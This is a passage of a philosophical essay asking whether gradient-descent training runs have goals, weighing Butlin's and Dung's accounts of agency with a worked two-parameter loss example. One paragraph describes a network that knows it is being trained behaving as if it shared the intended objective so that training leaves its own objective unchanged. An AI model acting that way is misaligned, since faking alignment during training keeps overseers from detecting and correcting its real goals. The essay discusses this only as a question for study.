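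Gradient descent does have something a little like a counterfactual model, though. A slope measures how the loss would change if a parameter changed. In the two-parameter example, the slopes at (0, 0) give a predicted drop in loss of 0.8 for a step to (0.2, 0.2). The actual drop is 0.64, because the slope flattens along the way. The prediction is good for tiny steps and gets worse for larger ones, and gradient descent never compares it with the result. Whether this counts as a model of outcomes depends on how strictly we define a model, but it is much less than knowing that one is in a maze.

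The lack matters most when a network has its own objective and understands that it is being trained. *Deep Learning for Physicists* explains that such a network could behave as if it shared the intended objective, so that training doesn't change its own. An engineer might suspect this and design a test to expose it, but the training run can't, because the loss would be low whether or not the network shared the intended objective.

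It is hardest to determine whether a training process has its own standard of success. Suppose an engineer means to write the loss (*w*1 + *w*2 − 1)² but types a plus sign before the last 1. The run goes smoothly to the line *w*1 + *w*2 = −1 and stays there. It has failed by the engineer's standard, but it has done exactly what a run with this loss does, and nothing in it could detect the mistake. This may suggest that the only standard of success for training is the engineers'.

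But a standard can be something's own without originating in it. Butlin holds that learning processes themselves have functions, which come from natural selection or from the people who design them. If a frog's detector can have a purpose because of how it came about, it seems arbitrary to deny one to a training run because engineers built it. The typing mistake shows that a run has at least two standards, what its designers built it to do and what its loss rewards, and that these can conflict. A similar conflict arises when the frog snaps at an airgun pellet.

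### Whether these criteria are too strict

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and seeks to maintain them when something disturbs it. Dung interprets "aims" and "seeks" in Dennett's way, so no deeper mental state is necessary. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator doesn't because it has no state that it keeps returning to.

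A training run would apparently qualify as minimally goal-directed, at least when it settles and recovers as the two-parameter run does. It would do badly on Dung's other dimensions. It continues by itself for weeks, but somebody has to start it, and it affects little besides numbers in a computer. It has no beliefs or reasons, and it lacks a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which is Dung's minimal condition for planning. But minimal goal-directedness doesn't require planning or acting for reasons in his account, although both presuppose it. So these shortcomings don't show that a run has no goal.

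Dung's approach also shows how much the stricter criteria would exclude. He distinguishes habitual control, in which an animal learns which actions are rewarded, from goal-directed control, in which it evaluates actions by their expected outcomes. It isn't clear how many animals have goal-directed control. If having goals required it, many animals that seem to be looking for food might have no goals. Dung still regards habitual control as showing preferences between states of the world.

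Dung also has a stricter standard than Butlin for acting for reasons. He argues that searching ahead with a model is only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons takes beliefs and perhaps the ability to reflect on one's reasons. So the two disagree about which level of agency a given machine has reached, though both accept that there are levels below acting for reasons. They also disagree about the lowest level. Dung thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately, whereas Butlin denies that such a model is an agent if it has only learned to predict the next word, because its outputs had no effect on its inputs during training.

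Some people will find Butlin's criterion too strict in another way. Suppose that one mouse learns by reward and another learns from recordings of the first mouse's routes, until the two behave identically in every maze. On his view only the first is an agent, since only it learned its turns because of what they led to. Yet if we block a corridor, both find the same way round, and an observer would predict both in the same way. Butlin accepts this because he thinks agency depends on a system's history. He also says that his account of goals isn't meant to cover everything people call goal-directed, so it can't easily show that training has no goal in any sense.

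Under looser definitions, training easily counts as pursuing a goal. *Agency from a causal perspective* interprets agency as acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction, and a run acts as if it were trying to direct its parameters toward low loss. *Discovering Agents* offers an experimental test, in which we change one variable while holding others fixed and see what responds. An agent should adapt if its actions affect the world differently, so we can reverse the effect of *w*1, making the sum fall when *w*1 rises. The loss becomes (−*w*1 + *w*2 − 1)². From (0, 0), the run immediately adapts without new instructions, lowering *w*1 and raising *w*2 until it reaches (−0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero.

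It is debatable whether this is the right kind of adaptation. The run's policy changed if we describe it as "when the parameters are (0, 0), raise both", but not if we describe it as "subtract a tenth of the slope", because then only the slope changed. We can get a clear answer from the test only after we decide what the run is responding to.

A ball rolling in a trough shaped like the two-parameter loss illustrates the worry about loose definitions. Suppose the trough is filled with thick oil, so the ball doesn't overshoot. The ball rolls to the nearest point at the bottom, returns to the bottom if we push it up the side, and stays where it ends up if we push it along the trough. If we confine it to a groove, it still reaches the bottom by the only path open to it. The ball does everything the run does, so if its goal-directedness is negligible, it is hard to see how the run's behaviour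 alone could justify calling the run much more goal-directed.

However, a training run differs from a ball rolling into a valley in two ways. Engineers built the run to lower the loss, so it can malfunction, whereas nobody built a natural valley to collect balls. A network with a million parameters also usually has far more ways around an obstacle than a ball in a trough. If a thousand parameters are held fixed, the rest will often compensate. Flint would count this as a difference of degree, since the ball has a little of the same property. Neither difference depends on whether the loss has one best solution or a whole line of them.
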